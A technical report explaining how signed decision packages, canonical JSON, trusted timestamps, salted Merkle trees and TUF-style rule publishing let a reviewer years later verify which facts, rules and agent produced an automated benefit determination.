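# Cryptographic signing of automated decisions: proving which facts, which rules and which agent produced a determination

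## What a signed decision package records and who relies on it

A signed decision package is a record of a single decision that software made or helped to make, with a digital signature covering the whole record. It holds the outcome, the input facts, the exact version of the rules, the time, the program that ran and the official or software agent that vouched for the result. Even someone who does not trust the organisation that made the decision can use the package years later to check what the software applied and whether anyone has changed the record since. In this report, a determination is the outcome in one case, such as an amount of benefit or a refusal, and a rule set is the rules behind it in a form a program can run.

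Public authorities that calculate benefits or taxes can use such records when people appeal against their decisions. Much of the recent work on formats comes from companies that build controls for AI agents, which face much the same problem. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) describes a growing family of Internet-Drafts (working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which lapse after six months) that define signed "receipts" for what an agent did, under which policy and with whose approval.

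### A benefit decision challenged five years later

Suppose that a housing authority's software decides a claim on 14 March 2026. The claimant pays 900 a month in rent and has a monthly income of 1,420. Rule set 2026.3 pays 70% of the rent, less 20% of any income above 1,000:

0.7 × 900 − 0.2 × (1,420 − 1,000) = 630 − 84 = 546

In 2031 the claimant challenges the amount. She says her income was 1,240, which would have given her 582, and she doubts that the authority applied the right version of the rules. The authority replies with an entry from its own log, which is the only log that exists.

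A reviewer, perhaps a tribunal or an ombudsman, now has to establish which facts the software used, which rules it applied and when, which running program produced the figure, and which agent vouched for it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, asks them to design systems so that outsiders can scrutinise who made a decision, under what authority and how. It also says systems should keep old versions of their rules and be able to run them, because agencies sometimes have to make backdated decisions under the law as it stood on the earlier date.

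A decision package's file format can't settle who is legally responsible for the decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance for people who commission Australian federal statutes, requires a provision that authorises automated decisions to nominate, by position or title, someone who bears ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of the agency. A program can therefore sign a package while a department secretary who never saw the decision is responsible for it.

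Real disputes like this can be very large. Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who look after someone with a disability, and carers who earn more than a weekly limit lose it. In its *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025), the UK government accepted that its guidance on averaging fluctuating earnings had misstated the law since 2015. The Department for Work and Pensions is reviewing more than 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, according to its *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*. It has the information it needs for most of these carers, but it may not for some older cases because data protection law limits how long it can keep personal data, and those carers will have to fill in an online form, as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *Progress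 on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026). The independent review also asked for staff to record whether and how they averaged a carer's earnings. The department has since added this to its guidance, and the change suggests that earlier files did not reliably show it.

### Why the operator's log does not settle it

A log is a file to which a program adds a line for each event. Whoever administers the machine can usually rewrite the file, and an honest authority cannot prove that it did not. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, starts from the problem that the party under question is often the one that produced the record. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, adds that a malicious or compromised log operator can silently omit entries as well as alter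 them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says that users must not be able to alter an audit trail. This requirement covers the clerks who use the system, but does not address what the agency's own administrators or its software supplier could do.

Suppliers are a concern because they may be able to alter records. The British Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, over shortfalls that appeared in its accounting system, Horizon. In 2008 a subpostmaster saw staff of the supplier, Fujitsu, altering branch accounts remotely without the subpostmasters' knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *Remote access is the Post Office's known unknown*. The courts presumed that the computer had worked correctly unless the defendant could show otherwise. Defendants could not, because the Post Office did not disclose the bugs it knew of in Horizon, and more than 700 people were wrongly convicted,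 according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* asked for views on changing the presumption.

Signed records would have helped with only part of this. If each branch had signed its own entries with a key that Fujitsu did not hold, a remote alteration would have shown up. But if a bug had miscounted the cash, the wrong figure would still have had a valid signature.

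A log can be a poor record of a decision even when nobody has tampered with anything. *Towards ProofWeave* (2026) observes that the agent's intent, the control's decision and the policy in force are typically stored separately. The housing authority's log might contain "546 paid", while the rules are in a code repository and the income figure is in a customer database that staff have updated every year since. The reviewer then has to guess which version of the rules and which income figure were used for each decision.

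### Rules that a program can run

"Rules as code" means issuing law or policy in a form that computers can execute. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the code*, a paper for the OECD, trace the term to a New Zealand government team and describe the goal as an official machine-readable version alongside the ordinary text. Without one, every agency and business translates the text into software for itself, and the translations can differ. In 2020 they considered the legal status of coded rules, version management and error correction unresolved. The Australian government's web platform ran a programme in which 13 agencies built 16 prototypes over 18 months, and it now offers rules as code in production, with date limits and version control for the rules, according to GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)*.

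Coded rules help the reviewer because they are normally deterministic, meaning that the same facts and rules always give the same answer. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) uses this property by having a third party re-run the policy on the recorded inputs and check whether the result matches the recorded decision. A pocket calculator is enough to do this for the housing claim. A real benefit may have hundreds of interlocking conditions, which makes it important that the reviewer can run the same file the authority ran. That file may still misread the statute, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that publishing the rules does not show that the code implements them correctly.

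### The cryptographic parts

A digest is a short fingerprint of data, computed by a hash function. The common function SHA-256 returns 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is one number or an entire statute book. If 1,420 becomes 1,240, the digest changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A package can therefore identify a large or private file without containing it. A digest can still reveal a private value, though. Chueayen points out that anyone can hash a list of likely values and look for a match, and there are only a few thousand plausible monthly incomes. The signer and verifier must also hash identical bytes, so they need an agreed way of writing out the data, called its canonical form.

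A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner gives to everyone. A signature is a value that the owner computes from the private key and a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, and the check fails if a single digit has changed.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named owner, usually until some date. In an agent certificate, an approving body also states that a given version of an agent may make a given class of determinations until a given date.

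A certificate is itself signed, so checking it requires another public key. This chain of checks must end at a trust anchor, a public key that the verifier accepts from a source other than the record under examination. The source matters because a forger can invent a package, sign it with a fresh key and enclose the matching public key. A careless verifier who uses the enclosed key will find the signature valid. Farley calls a signature that passes this way "strictly worse than no signature at all", since it creates false confidence.

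The signer writes the date inside a package, so an authority that still has its key in 2031 can date any package 14 March 2026. A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from a separate authority that a given digest existed at a given time. That separate authority doesn't need to see the data. *Mandato* (2026) puts these timestamps on batches of decision records so an auditor can check them without trusting the operator.

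### The package for the example

For the housing claim, the package could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Determination | housing benefit of 546 a month |
| Input facts | rent 900, income 1,420 |
| Rule set | version 2026.3, with the digest of its files |
| Time | 14 March 2026, with hour and time zone |
| Service identity | the authenticated name and release of the benefit software |
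| Certifying agent | the agent's name and version, with its agent certificate |
| Signature | the certifying agent's, over all the fields above |
| Trusted timestamp | from a separate authority, over the digest of the signed package |

Published formats cover parts of this list. The receipt that Chueayen defines has twelve required fields, including a digest of the request, the outcome, the time and the names of the policies applied. The sample receipt names one policy, "budget_guard". If the issuer later changes what budget_guard does, the old receipt still verifies but does not show which behaviour was in force. Farley addresses this with an optional field for a digest of the exact policy files, which anyone can recompute once the issuer publishes the files. *Brain API* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, includes a sample decision record that gives version numbers for its policies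 and lists the options the system rejected, with reasons. But the record has no signature and identifies the facts only by name, as in "ctx-user-profile". A name would be little use to the claimant in 2031, because her profile will have changed since 2026.

With the full package, the reviewer takes the keys from a trust anchor and checks the signature, the agent certificate and the timestamp. She then fetches rule set 2026.3, checks that its digest matches the one in the package, and runs the rules on the recorded facts. The result is 546. This answers the complaint about the rules, because version 2026.3 yields that figure on an income of 1,420. The package also shows that the authority relied on that income. The only remaining dispute is whether 1,420 was correct, which has to be settled with payslips.

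The claimant, the reviewer, auditors and the authority all rely on the package. An auditor can run the same check over thousands of cases, and the authority needs such a record to prove that it behaved properly.

### Who might cheat or make a mistake

How much a package is worth depends on whom one suspects.

- An outsider gets into the storage but has no key. He can change 546 to 646, and the signature check will then fail.
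- The operator runs the service and often controls the signing key as well. It can sign a second version of a package and throw away the first, or lose an awkward one. Only something outside its control, such as a timestamp or a copy in other hands, limits this.
- The rule publisher issues the rule sets. It might publish a faulty formula, or quietly replace the contents of 2026.3 and keep the number.
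- The certifying agent may vouch for a determination that it never checked, or that its certificate does not cover.
- A key thief can sign whatever he likes, and his signatures look exactly like genuine ones. Farley notes that every receipt under a stolen key becomes suspect, the honest ones included.

In a small authority, the operator may also write the rules and hold all the keys. The independent parties are then the timestamp authority and anyone who kept a copy.

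### Four properties to keep apart

- Integrity: nobody has altered the record since its signing.
- Authorship: the service or agent named in the record is the one that signed it.
- Completeness: no relevant record is missing.
- Correctness: the facts were true, and the rules were lawful and properly applied.

A valid signature shows integrity, and also authorship if the key comes from a trust anchor and has not been stolen. It makes tampering detectable but does not prevent it. A signature alone also does not show that the record is complete. Farley describes how an operator can remove the latest entries from a linked series of receipts and the rest will still verify. The latest entry is often the one the operator would most like to hide. A record of a decision also does not prove that anything happened afterwards. The package shows that the authority awarded 546, but another record would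 be needed to show that the authority paid it.

Signatures cannot show that a decision is correct, and Chueayen lists correctness among the things a receipt does not cover. If the British government had signed every Carer's Allowance decision from 2015 on, all the signatures would have been valid and the guidance would still have been wrong. However, the department would have had the earnings figure and the version of the guidance used in each case, at least for as long as the law let it keep that figure.

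## How published formats bind facts, rules, time and signer

To turn the housing decision into a signed package, the authority's software has to encode it as one exact sequence of bytes, sign that sequence, and get an outside party to date it. The published formats mostly agree on these steps but differ in small rules, some of which determine whether a particular forgery works.

### Building the package

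The software first collects the fields and writes them in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```
{
  "time": "2026-03-14T10:05:00Z",
  "outcome": 546.00,
  "facts": {"rent": 900, "income": 1420},
  "rules": "2026.3",
  "service": "housing-benefit 7.1",
  "agent": "benefit-decider 4.2"
}
```

The example leaves out the digests of the rule files and the agent certificate, which take 64 characters each.

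JSON allows many spellings of the same data. A program can reorder the fields, add spaces, or write 546.00 as 546 or 5.46e2, and each spelling has a different digest. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define a single spelling. They remove the spaces between elements, sort the field names at every level, and write numbers and text the way JavaScript does. The example becomes one line:

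```
{"agent":"benefit-decider 4.2","facts":{"income":1420,"rent":900},"outcome":546,"rules":"2026.3","service":"housing-benefit 7.1","time":"2026-03-14T10:05:00Z"}
```

This is 159 bytes long, and any program that follows the rules gets the same 159 bytes from either version.

JSON Web Signature, an older format, avoids the problem by encoding the data as an opaque block of characters and signing the block. Rundgren and colleagues prefer a canonical form because the signed record stays ordinary JSON, which people and logging tools can read. However, the signer and verifier must implement the rules for producing that form identically. XML signatures, which used canonical forms earlier, often failed to validate because developers interpreted the intricate rules differently.

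If the authority wrote its rules version as a number, 2026.30 would turn into 2026.3, and two rule sets would share a label. The quotation marks around "2026.3" prevent this. Rundgren and colleagues also advise putting quotation marks around numbers that JavaScript cannot hold exactly, such as sums of money with pence. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) bans fractions altogether. Dates can cause false alarms because some parsers convert "10:05:00Z" to an internal date and later write it back as "10:05:00.000Z", which makes a genuine package fail its signature check.

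The software hashes the 159 bytes with SHA-256, puts a fixed record-type label in front of the digest, and signs the two together. Most of the new formats use Ed25519, a signature scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures.

The formats differ in which bytes they sign. Farley signs the canonical text directly and forbids hashing it first, because Ed25519 already hashes its input. Toraman signs a 21-byte label followed by the 32-byte digest. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, signs a label, the name of the algorithm and the digest written out as text. Any of these works if the signer and verifier use the same one, but specifications have been unclear about which bytes to sign. An early version of Farley's draft described two different signing inputs in different places. An outside developer who implemented version 0.1 of Abak's format found more than one plausible reading, and the reference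 verifiers accepted only one.

Finally the software attaches the signature. In Farley's layout the record has two parts:

```
{
  "payload": { ...the fields above... },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "housing-agent-2026",
    "sig": "...128 hexadecimal characters..."
  }
}
```

The "kid" entry is the key identifier, a short name that a verifier uses to look up the public key. It is outside the signed bytes, so Farley also requires the same identifier inside the payload, as the issuer's name.

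### Getting an outside date

To get a trusted timestamp, the software hashes the signed package, including the signature, and sends the digest to a timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines this exchange. The request contains the digest, the name of the hash function and usually a nonce, a large random number used only once. The authority replies with a signed token that repeats the digest and nonce and adds the time, a serial number and an identifier for the authority's policy. The software then checks that the digest and nonce match those it sent. Without the nonce, someone on the network could send back an old reply as if it were new.

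The timestamping authority may check the length of the digest but must not examine it in any other way, and it must not name the requester in the token. The token therefore shows only that the package existed by a certain time, not that the decision was right or that the housing authority made it. A token dated 10:07 on 14 March 2026 shows that the housing authority did not invent the package in 2031. But if the token dates from June 2026, the housing authority could have made the package on any day up to then and backdated it. Adams and colleagues suggest getting the token within minutes or hours of signing.

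A token can also record how accurate the clock is. Two tokens normally show which package came first only if their times differ by more than their combined margins. With a margin of one second each, the times must be more than two seconds apart. These margins could matter if a decision fell close to midnight on the day a new rule set took effect.

To prove when a decision was signed, the digest in a timestamp token has to cover the signature. In *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*, a standard for carrying these tokens in a binary signature format, Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert define one field for a token over the signature and another for a token over the content alone. They warn that confusing the two creates a vulnerability. Suppose the authority timestamped a draft decision in March 2026 but never signed it. In 2029, after the authority has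 withdrawn its signing key, a thief steals the key and signs the draft. A verifier who takes the 2026 token as the date of the signature will accept the forgery, because the signature appears to predate the withdrawal.

The timestamp token arrives only after signing, so the software has to attach it outside the signed part, where an attacker who can edit the file can remove it. Birkholz and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the whole file in storage and in transit. A reviewer should treat a file without a token as undated.

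### Checking the package, and changing 546 to 646

The reviewer in 2031 goes through the package in this order, and stops if a step fails:

1. She checks the raw text for repeated field names and then parses it.
2. She looks up the key identifier in her own list of keys and confirms that the list allows this key to sign housing determinations.
3. She puts the payload into canonical form again, hashes it, adds the label and checks the signature.
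4. She checks the token with the timestamping authority's key, compares its digest with the signed package, and confirms that its time falls within the validity period of the agent certificate.
5. She fetches the rules and runs them on the recorded facts.

An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R on an elliptic curve and a number S. The verifier computes k, a hash of R, the public key A and the message, and then tests whether

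S·B = R + k·A

where B is a fixed point that everyone knows. Only someone with the private key can find an S that fits. If anyone changes 546 to 646, one of the 159 bytes changes, the digest comes out completely different, k changes with it, and the two sides no longer match.

A more determined forger would not stop at editing the number. What fails depends on what else he can do:

| Who changes 546 to 646, and how | What fails |
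|---|---|
| An intruder edits the stored file | The signature check |
| An intruder edits it, signs it with his own key and encloses the public key | The key lookup, because the reviewer's list has no such key |
| The authority signs the new version with its real key and keeps the old token | The token check, because the digest belongs to the old package |
| The authority signs the new version and gets a new token | None of the signature checks, but the token dates from 2031 and the package from 2026 |

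Running the rules would expose all four. Rule set 2026.3 caps the payment at 70% of the rent, which is 630 on a rent of 900, so no income could produce 646. The authority would have to raise the recorded rent as well, to about 1,043 if it left the income unchanged. None of the steps would reveal that the authority had signed and timestamped two consistent versions on 14 March 2026. Detecting that requires a copy or a log held by someone else.

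If a clerk's software reorders the fields or writes 546 as 546.0, the signature remains valid because the canonical form is the same.

A reviewer can also make a mistake by using settings meant for live access control. When someone presents a receipt as proof of a current permission, Farley recommends rejecting it after 24 hours. With that limit on, the reviewer's software would reject every package from 2026. After an outside developer pointed out the problem, the August 2026 version of the draft clarified that the limit does not apply to archives.

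### Small rules and the attacks they stop

An attacker without any key can exploit repeated names by inserting a second outcome into the file, so that it contains `"outcome":646` and, further on, `"outcome":546`. A verifier whose parser keeps the last value, as many do, reads 546, rebuilds the original 159 bytes and finds the signature valid, but a payment program whose parser keeps the first value pays 646. Rundgren and colleagues forbid repeated names, and Abak requires the check to run on the raw text, because an ordinary parser silently drops one of the values. Toraman also rejects the names `__proto__`, `prototype` and `constructor`. In several programming languages, reading a field with one of these names alters the object that the program is building, which could change how the verifier's checks behave.

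The same gap between checking and using can occur inside a single program. Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, tested a record object rigged to return a different value the second time it was read, so that a program could verify the first value and act on the second. Sfiris's software makes one copy, freezes it, and uses it for both verifying and acting. It read the rigged object once, and the blocked decision stayed blocked. When Sfiris switched off the copying step, the attack worked. All the test cases were synthetic.

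**Labels.** The housing authority might also run an online calculator that gives people estimates signed with the same key. Someone who enters a higher rent could get a signed estimate of 646 and present it as a determination. The label in front of the digest prevents this. The calculator signs with a different label from the one the verifier adds for determinations, so the signature check fails. Abak has a separate label for each of four record types, and a verifier may not try another label if the first one fails. Toraman uses different labels for receipts and for the signed summaries of a log. Farley's signatures have no label, but the signed payload must contain a field for the type of receipt, which gives the same protection as long as every verifier checks it.

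A record usually names its signature algorithm, and an attacker can exploit a verifier that trusts this label. The best-known attack uses HMAC, a method in which signer and verifier share one secret key. The attacker labels a forged record as HMAC and computes its code using the signer's public key as the secret. A badly written verifier then runs HMAC with the same public key, gets the same code and accepts the forgery.

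Abak prevents this by treating the algorithm name in the record as information only. The verifier's own configuration determines the key and the algorithm together. Toraman permits one algorithm and rejects any other name before doing any cryptography. In Chueayen's format, the version number fixes the algorithm. Farley instead tells verifiers to use the algorithm the receipt declares, partly so that issuers can change algorithms over time. All the algorithms on Farley's list use a private and a public key, which rules out the HMAC trick if verifiers keep to the list. But the list is open-ended, and it seems safer for a verifier to record which algorithm goes with each key and refuse anything else.

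Sfiris allows HMAC as an alternative to Ed25519 within one trusted domain. But anyone who can check an HMAC code can also produce one, so even if nobody has cheated, the code would not prove anything to the claimant's tribunal.

Even the Ed25519 specification lets verifiers choose whether to multiply both sides of the verification equation by 8. The check with the multiplication accepts some signatures that the check without it rejects, so a dishonest signer could make a package that one reviewer finds valid and another finds invalid. Toraman therefore requires the stricter check, without the multiplication.

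The first published versions of Farley's draft did not clearly forbid verifying a receipt with a key enclosed in it. A public stress test of one version exposed the gap. Farley then banned the practice and added test records that a correct verifier must reject. The verifier must get the key elsewhere, such as from a web address with an authenticated owner or a file installed by its administrator. Chueayen keeps the public key in the receipt but requires the verifier to compare it with a copy it already trusts, which makes the enclosed key redundant but harmless.

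### Binding facts without showing them

A tribunal may see all the facts in the package. The authority might also have to show the package to a landlord or an outside auditor who does not need to know the claimant's income. The authority could replace the income with a digest, but if the income is a whole number between 0 and 10,000, a reader can find it by hashing at most 10,001 guesses. Hashing the rent and income together does not help much, because rents up to 3,000 give about 30 million pairs, which a computer can test in seconds or minutes.

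The usual remedy is a salt, a random value that the software hashes together with the fact. Farley requires a separate salt of at least 16 bytes for each field and recommends 32. Someone testing the guess 1,420 would then have to guess the salt too, and a 16-byte salt has 2^128 possible values.

The software can combine the salted fields in a Merkle tree, which is a way of hashing many items in pairs until one digest, the root, covers them all. Suppose the authority also recorded the number of adults and the postcode. In Farley's construction the fields go in alphabetical order, and ‖ means joining bytes:

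```
leaf(income) = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ {"name":"income","salt":"...","value":1420})
left         = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ leaf(adults) ‖ leaf(income))
right        = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ leaf(postcode) ‖ leaf(rent))
root         = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)
```

The package contains only the root, and the signature covers it. To reveal the income, the authority hands over the value 1,420, its salt, its position in the tree, the number of leaves, and the digests leaf(adults) and right. The reviewer recomputes the root and compares it with the one in the package. She learns nothing about the other three facts, because she doesn't have their salts. Revealing one fact from a tree of a thousand would take ten digests.

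Each leaf includes the name of its field, so the authority cannot pass off the rent of 900 as an income of 900. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from presenting a pair of joined digests as a field. The shape of the tree determines how many digests a proof needs. With five facts, the fifth leaf joins the tree just below the root and needs only one digest as proof. A program that pads the tree to eight leaves would require three digests and reject a genuine disclosure.

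Farley points authorities that don't need a tree to SD-JWT, a simpler alternative that puts the salted digests in a plain list. Neither the salt nor the tree controls what happens after disclosure. Farley has so far left out any way to tie a disclosure to one recipient, so a landlord who receives the income and its salt can prove the figure to anyone else.

Salts also do not protect a fact that people can calculate. The package shows an outcome of 546 under rule set 2026.3, which the authority publishes. A landlord who knows that the rent is 900 can work backwards:

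1,000 + (630 − 546) / 0.2 = 1,420

To keep the income from him, the authority would have to hide the outcome as well.

If the authority later deletes the facts and their salts, nobody can open those fields, but the signature on the package stays valid. That could suit an authority that must delete personal data after some years. The reviewer would then have proof that a determination existed but could not rerun the rules.

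Other formats rely on a secret key instead of salts. Toraman lets the organisation compute a keyed digest (HMAC) of values that are easy to guess. An outsider can then neither guess the value nor check it, and if the organisation destroys the key, it can no longer open the digest either. Chueayen accepts the same trade-off for issuers that need pseudonymity. Abak warns about guessing but keeps ordinary SHA-256 in the standard fields, and tells developers not to substitute salted digests without saying so, because that would change what the field means.

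### When the package cites a source

The claimant says that her income was 1,240. The authority could add a line to the package attributing the figure of 1,420 to the tax office. But the authority would have written and signed the whole line, including the tax office's name and key identifier, so the signature would prove only that the authority made the claim and would give the figure no independent support.

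Farley has a field for stronger evidence. Each entry gives the kind of evidence, its state (such as "satisfied", "stale" or "failed"), a reference to the underlying document or its digest, and optionally a date. The source can sign these items itself. A reviewer may count the entry as independent support only under four conditions:

- The entry contains the source's own signature.
- She got the source's public key from outside the package, and its identifier matches the one in the entry.
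- She has reason, again from outside the package, to believe that the signer of the package does not control that key.
- The signature is valid for exactly these items.

Two different keys are not enough, because the housing authority can generate a second key and call it the tax office's. Abak similarly requires an outside witness to have a different identity and a different key, and the verifier must have explicitly accepted the witness as independent.

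Farley describes two forgeries that these conditions catch. In one, the authority copies the identifier of the tax office's real key into the entry without a valid signature. In the other, it signs the tax office's line with its own key. Both packages pass the ordinary signature check, so software that shows the reviewer a green tick next to "tax office" would mislead her. If the authority uses selective disclosure, it must show such an entry in full, since "satisfied" without a visible source would be just as misleading.

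Even when the tax office's signature is genuine, the reviewer has to check that the reference and date fit this claim. The signed items contain nothing from the package itself, so the authority could attach last year's statement or one about somebody else. If the reference and date fit, the authority can show that the tax office reported 1,420, and the claimant has to dispute the figure with the tax office.

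The same caution applies to people's names. Toraman's format has a field for the person who approved an action, but he treats it as a label that the receipt does not authenticate.

### An earlier model from software supply chains

Software companies faced a related problem earlier. A customer who installs a program may want to know that someone has checked how the supplier built it, without having to inspect every component. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that rates how well producers protect their build process, defines a signed record for this purpose called a *verification summary*. A verifier examines a program together with signed statements about its origin, applies a policy, and signs a summary that gives the verifier's identity, the time, the policy, the digests of the statements and the result, PASSED or FAILED. The housing package has nearly the same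 fields, with the certifying agent as the verifier, the rule set as the policy and 546 in place of PASSED.

Two of its rules would be useful for determinations. A verifier may omit the list of inputs, but any list it gives must include every statement the verifier used, with a digest for each. Consumers must also accept only particular pairs of signer and verifier. For example, GitHub may sign for its own build service but not for Google's. Similarly, the reviewer's list of keys should tie the housing agent's key to housing determinations, so that it could not sign a tax assessment.

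SLSA's *verification summary* must include an address for the policy, but a digest is optional, so the content at that address could change later. A revised schema can also record the version of each component of the verifier, which corresponds to recording which release of the benefit software ran.

The summary serves a different purpose, though. It lets a customer trust the verifier instead of repeating its work, and it lets a supplier keep details of its build process confidential. The housing claimant does not trust the verifier, and her reviewer wants to repeat the work.

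### Three formats for decisions by software

Version 03 of Farley's draft and version 01 of Toraman's are from August 2026, and Abak's paper on version 0.2 of AIREP is from September. All three formats had earlier versions. Toraman's draft builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an IETF architecture in which issuers register signed statements in a log that others can inspect.

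| | Farley | Abak | Toraman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Allow, deny, limit the rate or require approval | An instruction such as release, block or escalate to a human | One of seven words, such as ALLOWED, BLOCKED or EXECUTED |
| Input facts | Optional digest of the data, optional tree of salted fields | Reference to the input and its digest | Plain or keyed digest of the parameters, optional digest of the decision inputs |
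| Rules | Optional policy digest | Stated basis for the decision, with no exact version required | Optional rule label, optional policy digest |
| Time | Set by the issuer | Sequence number, with outside time from a witness | Set by the issuer |
| Signer | Issuer's identifier, which must match the key identifier | Producer whose key the verifier has accepted | Key identifier, with the agent's name in a separate field |

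None of the three formats is a standard. Farley's and Toraman's documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit. Toraman's is marked as intended for the standards track, but that is only an aim. Abak, an independent researcher, describes the third format as experimental. An outside developer's verifier gave the expected result in 17 of 18 test cases for version 0.2 of that format, and the project attributes the remaining case to a mistake in the expected results. Nobody outside the project had yet built both a producer and a verifier for the same version. The timestamp protocol, by contrast, has been on the IETF's standards track since 2001. The canonical form that all three formats depend on is defined in an informational document, not a standard.

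The formats also have no obvious place for the amount a benefit authority awards, such as 546. They were designed for software agents that ask permission to use a tool, where the answer is usually yes or no. With Farley's format, the authority could define a new type of receipt that includes an amount. With Abak's, it could store the decision letter separately and put the letter's digest in the output field. Toraman's format does not allow additional fields, so the authority would have to include only a digest of the data containing the amount, or put the amount in a separate signed document.

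Abak has the most careful treatment of what happens after a decision. The format has four types of record, which for the housing claim would cover the award of 546, the payment instruction, the payment system's report that it paid, and somebody's observation that the money arrived. The instruction record contains a digest of the authorised payment, and the payment record contains a digest of the payment made. If the authority awarded 546 and the payment system sent 646, the two digests would differ. Matching digests show that the records agree, but they don't prove that the money moved. Each record must also list what it does and does not cover, although the producer writes that list too.

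Toraman similarly says a receipt does not show that the recorded inputs were true or complete, or that a named person approved the action before it ran. EXECUTED means only that the system sent or attempted the action.

For the housing claim, these formats are weakest at letting a reviewer run the rules again. Abak says the format does not require enough information about the policy to reconstruct a past decision. Toraman includes fields for digests of the policy and the inputs but does not define how to compute them, so two producers can get different values from the same data. A reviewer with such a receipt would know that the authority had committed to some set of rules, but would still have to ask the authority which files to hash and how.

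## Publishing rule sets so that a past version can be proved

The housing package has the label "2026.3" under a valid signature, which proves that the authority wrote the label but not which rules it stood for. Suppose the published formula took off 15% of income above 1,000, but a bug in the software made it 20%. The claimant should have received 630 − 0.15 × 420 = 567 a month, but she got 546. In 2031 someone at the authority could change 15 to 20 in the rule file, keep the label and send the file to the reviewer. The reviewer would run it and get 546, and every signature would still be valid.

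If the package also contains a digest of the rules, the edited file will not match it. A real rule set has many files, though, so the publisher and the reviewer need the same method for combining them into one digest. The reviewer must also be able to find the files five years later.

### One digest for many files

Farley sets out a method in full:

1. Hash each file separately, over its exact bytes.
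2. List the file names with their digests, sorted by name.
3. Add the name of the rule engine (the program that runs the rules) and the name of the method itself.
4. Put the list in canonical form and hash it.

For the housing rules, the list might look like this:

```
{
  "construction": "acta-policy-digest-v1",
  "engine": "housing-rules",
  "files": [
    {"name": "couples.rules", "sha256": "..."},
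    {"name": "single.rules", "sha256": "..."}
  ]
}
```

The digest of this list goes into the package. The list must be sorted because two computers may read the same folder in different orders. Because the list includes file names, renaming a file or swapping the contents of two files also changes the digest.

Farley forbids joining all the files and hashing the result once, although this would be simpler. Two files containing "ab" and "c" give the same joined text as two files containing "a" and "bc", so both pairs have the same digest, which begins ba7816bf. In the housing rules, suppose the last line of couples.rules makes the program ignore the first 50 of income. If someone moves this line to the top of single.rules, the joined text stays the same, but single claimants now get up to 10 a month more and couples up to 10 less. A separator between the files doesn't solve the problem,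 because a file can contain the separator.

The publisher then puts the files online at an address that contains the digest. The reviewer downloads them, hashes each one, rebuilds the list and compares the result with the digest in the package. She does not need to trust the web server, or even use it, because the same check would work on a copy that a library or a tenants' charity could have saved in 2026. But someone has to have saved the files, because they cannot be recovered from the digest.

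Farley's method leaves some gaps for a benefit authority. The published file includes the date the publisher generated it, but this date is not in the hashed list, so anyone can change it without affecting the digest. The list also has no place for a version number, publisher or date of effect. The authority could fill these gaps by adding a small file with these details, say release.json, to the rule set itself.

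Older releases of Farley's software cut the digest to 16 hexadecimal characters, and he advises verifiers to treat these short values only as labels. A dishonest publisher with an ordinary computer could find two rule sets with the same 16 characters after roughly 2^32 (four billion) attempts.

### Who approved the rules, and which version is the latest

A matching digest identifies the files but not the people who approved them, and it does not show the benefit software whether a newer version exists. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification that addresses both problems for software updates, which carry much the same dangers as downloaded benefit rules. Work on TUF began in late 2009 and drew on earlier research that had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

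TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the other roles use |
| Targets | The names, lengths and digests of the files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every such list |
| Timestamp | The digest of the snapshot, signed again at short intervals |

Each role can require a minimum number of signatures, known as a threshold. The housing authority could require two signatures out of three from its legal, policy and IT departments, so that nobody could release rules with a single stolen key. The targets role can also delegate part of its power, for example by letting the housing department sign only files in the housing folder.

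Suppose the benefit software looks for new rules every morning. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signatures, the version number and the expiry date. If the version number is lower than the one it already holds, someone is replaying old files. If the file has expired, someone may be withholding new ones. The software then checks that the snapshot matches the digest in the timestamp file, that no version number in it has gone down and that no list has disappeared. If these checks pass, it fetches the list of rule files and the files, and discards anything with the wrong digest.

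These checks stop an intruder from bringing back version 2026.2, whose signatures are still valid, to take advantage of its rates. They also stop him from combining the income threshold of one version with the rent percentage of another, which would give a benefit that was never law. With stolen timestamp and snapshot keys, he could instead publish an enormous version number so that every later genuine version looks outdated. TUF handles this by having the software delete its stored version numbers once the publisher has replaced those keys.

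The blog post *Why does it need to be so TUF?* from Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools for open-source software, calls regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part" of the framework and describes the threat it guards against as fairly narrow. Re-signing still seems worthwhile for a benefit authority, because a broken download job does the same damage as an attacker. If a new version raises the benefit but never arrives, the software will keep paying the old amount, and without an expiry date nothing would flag the error.

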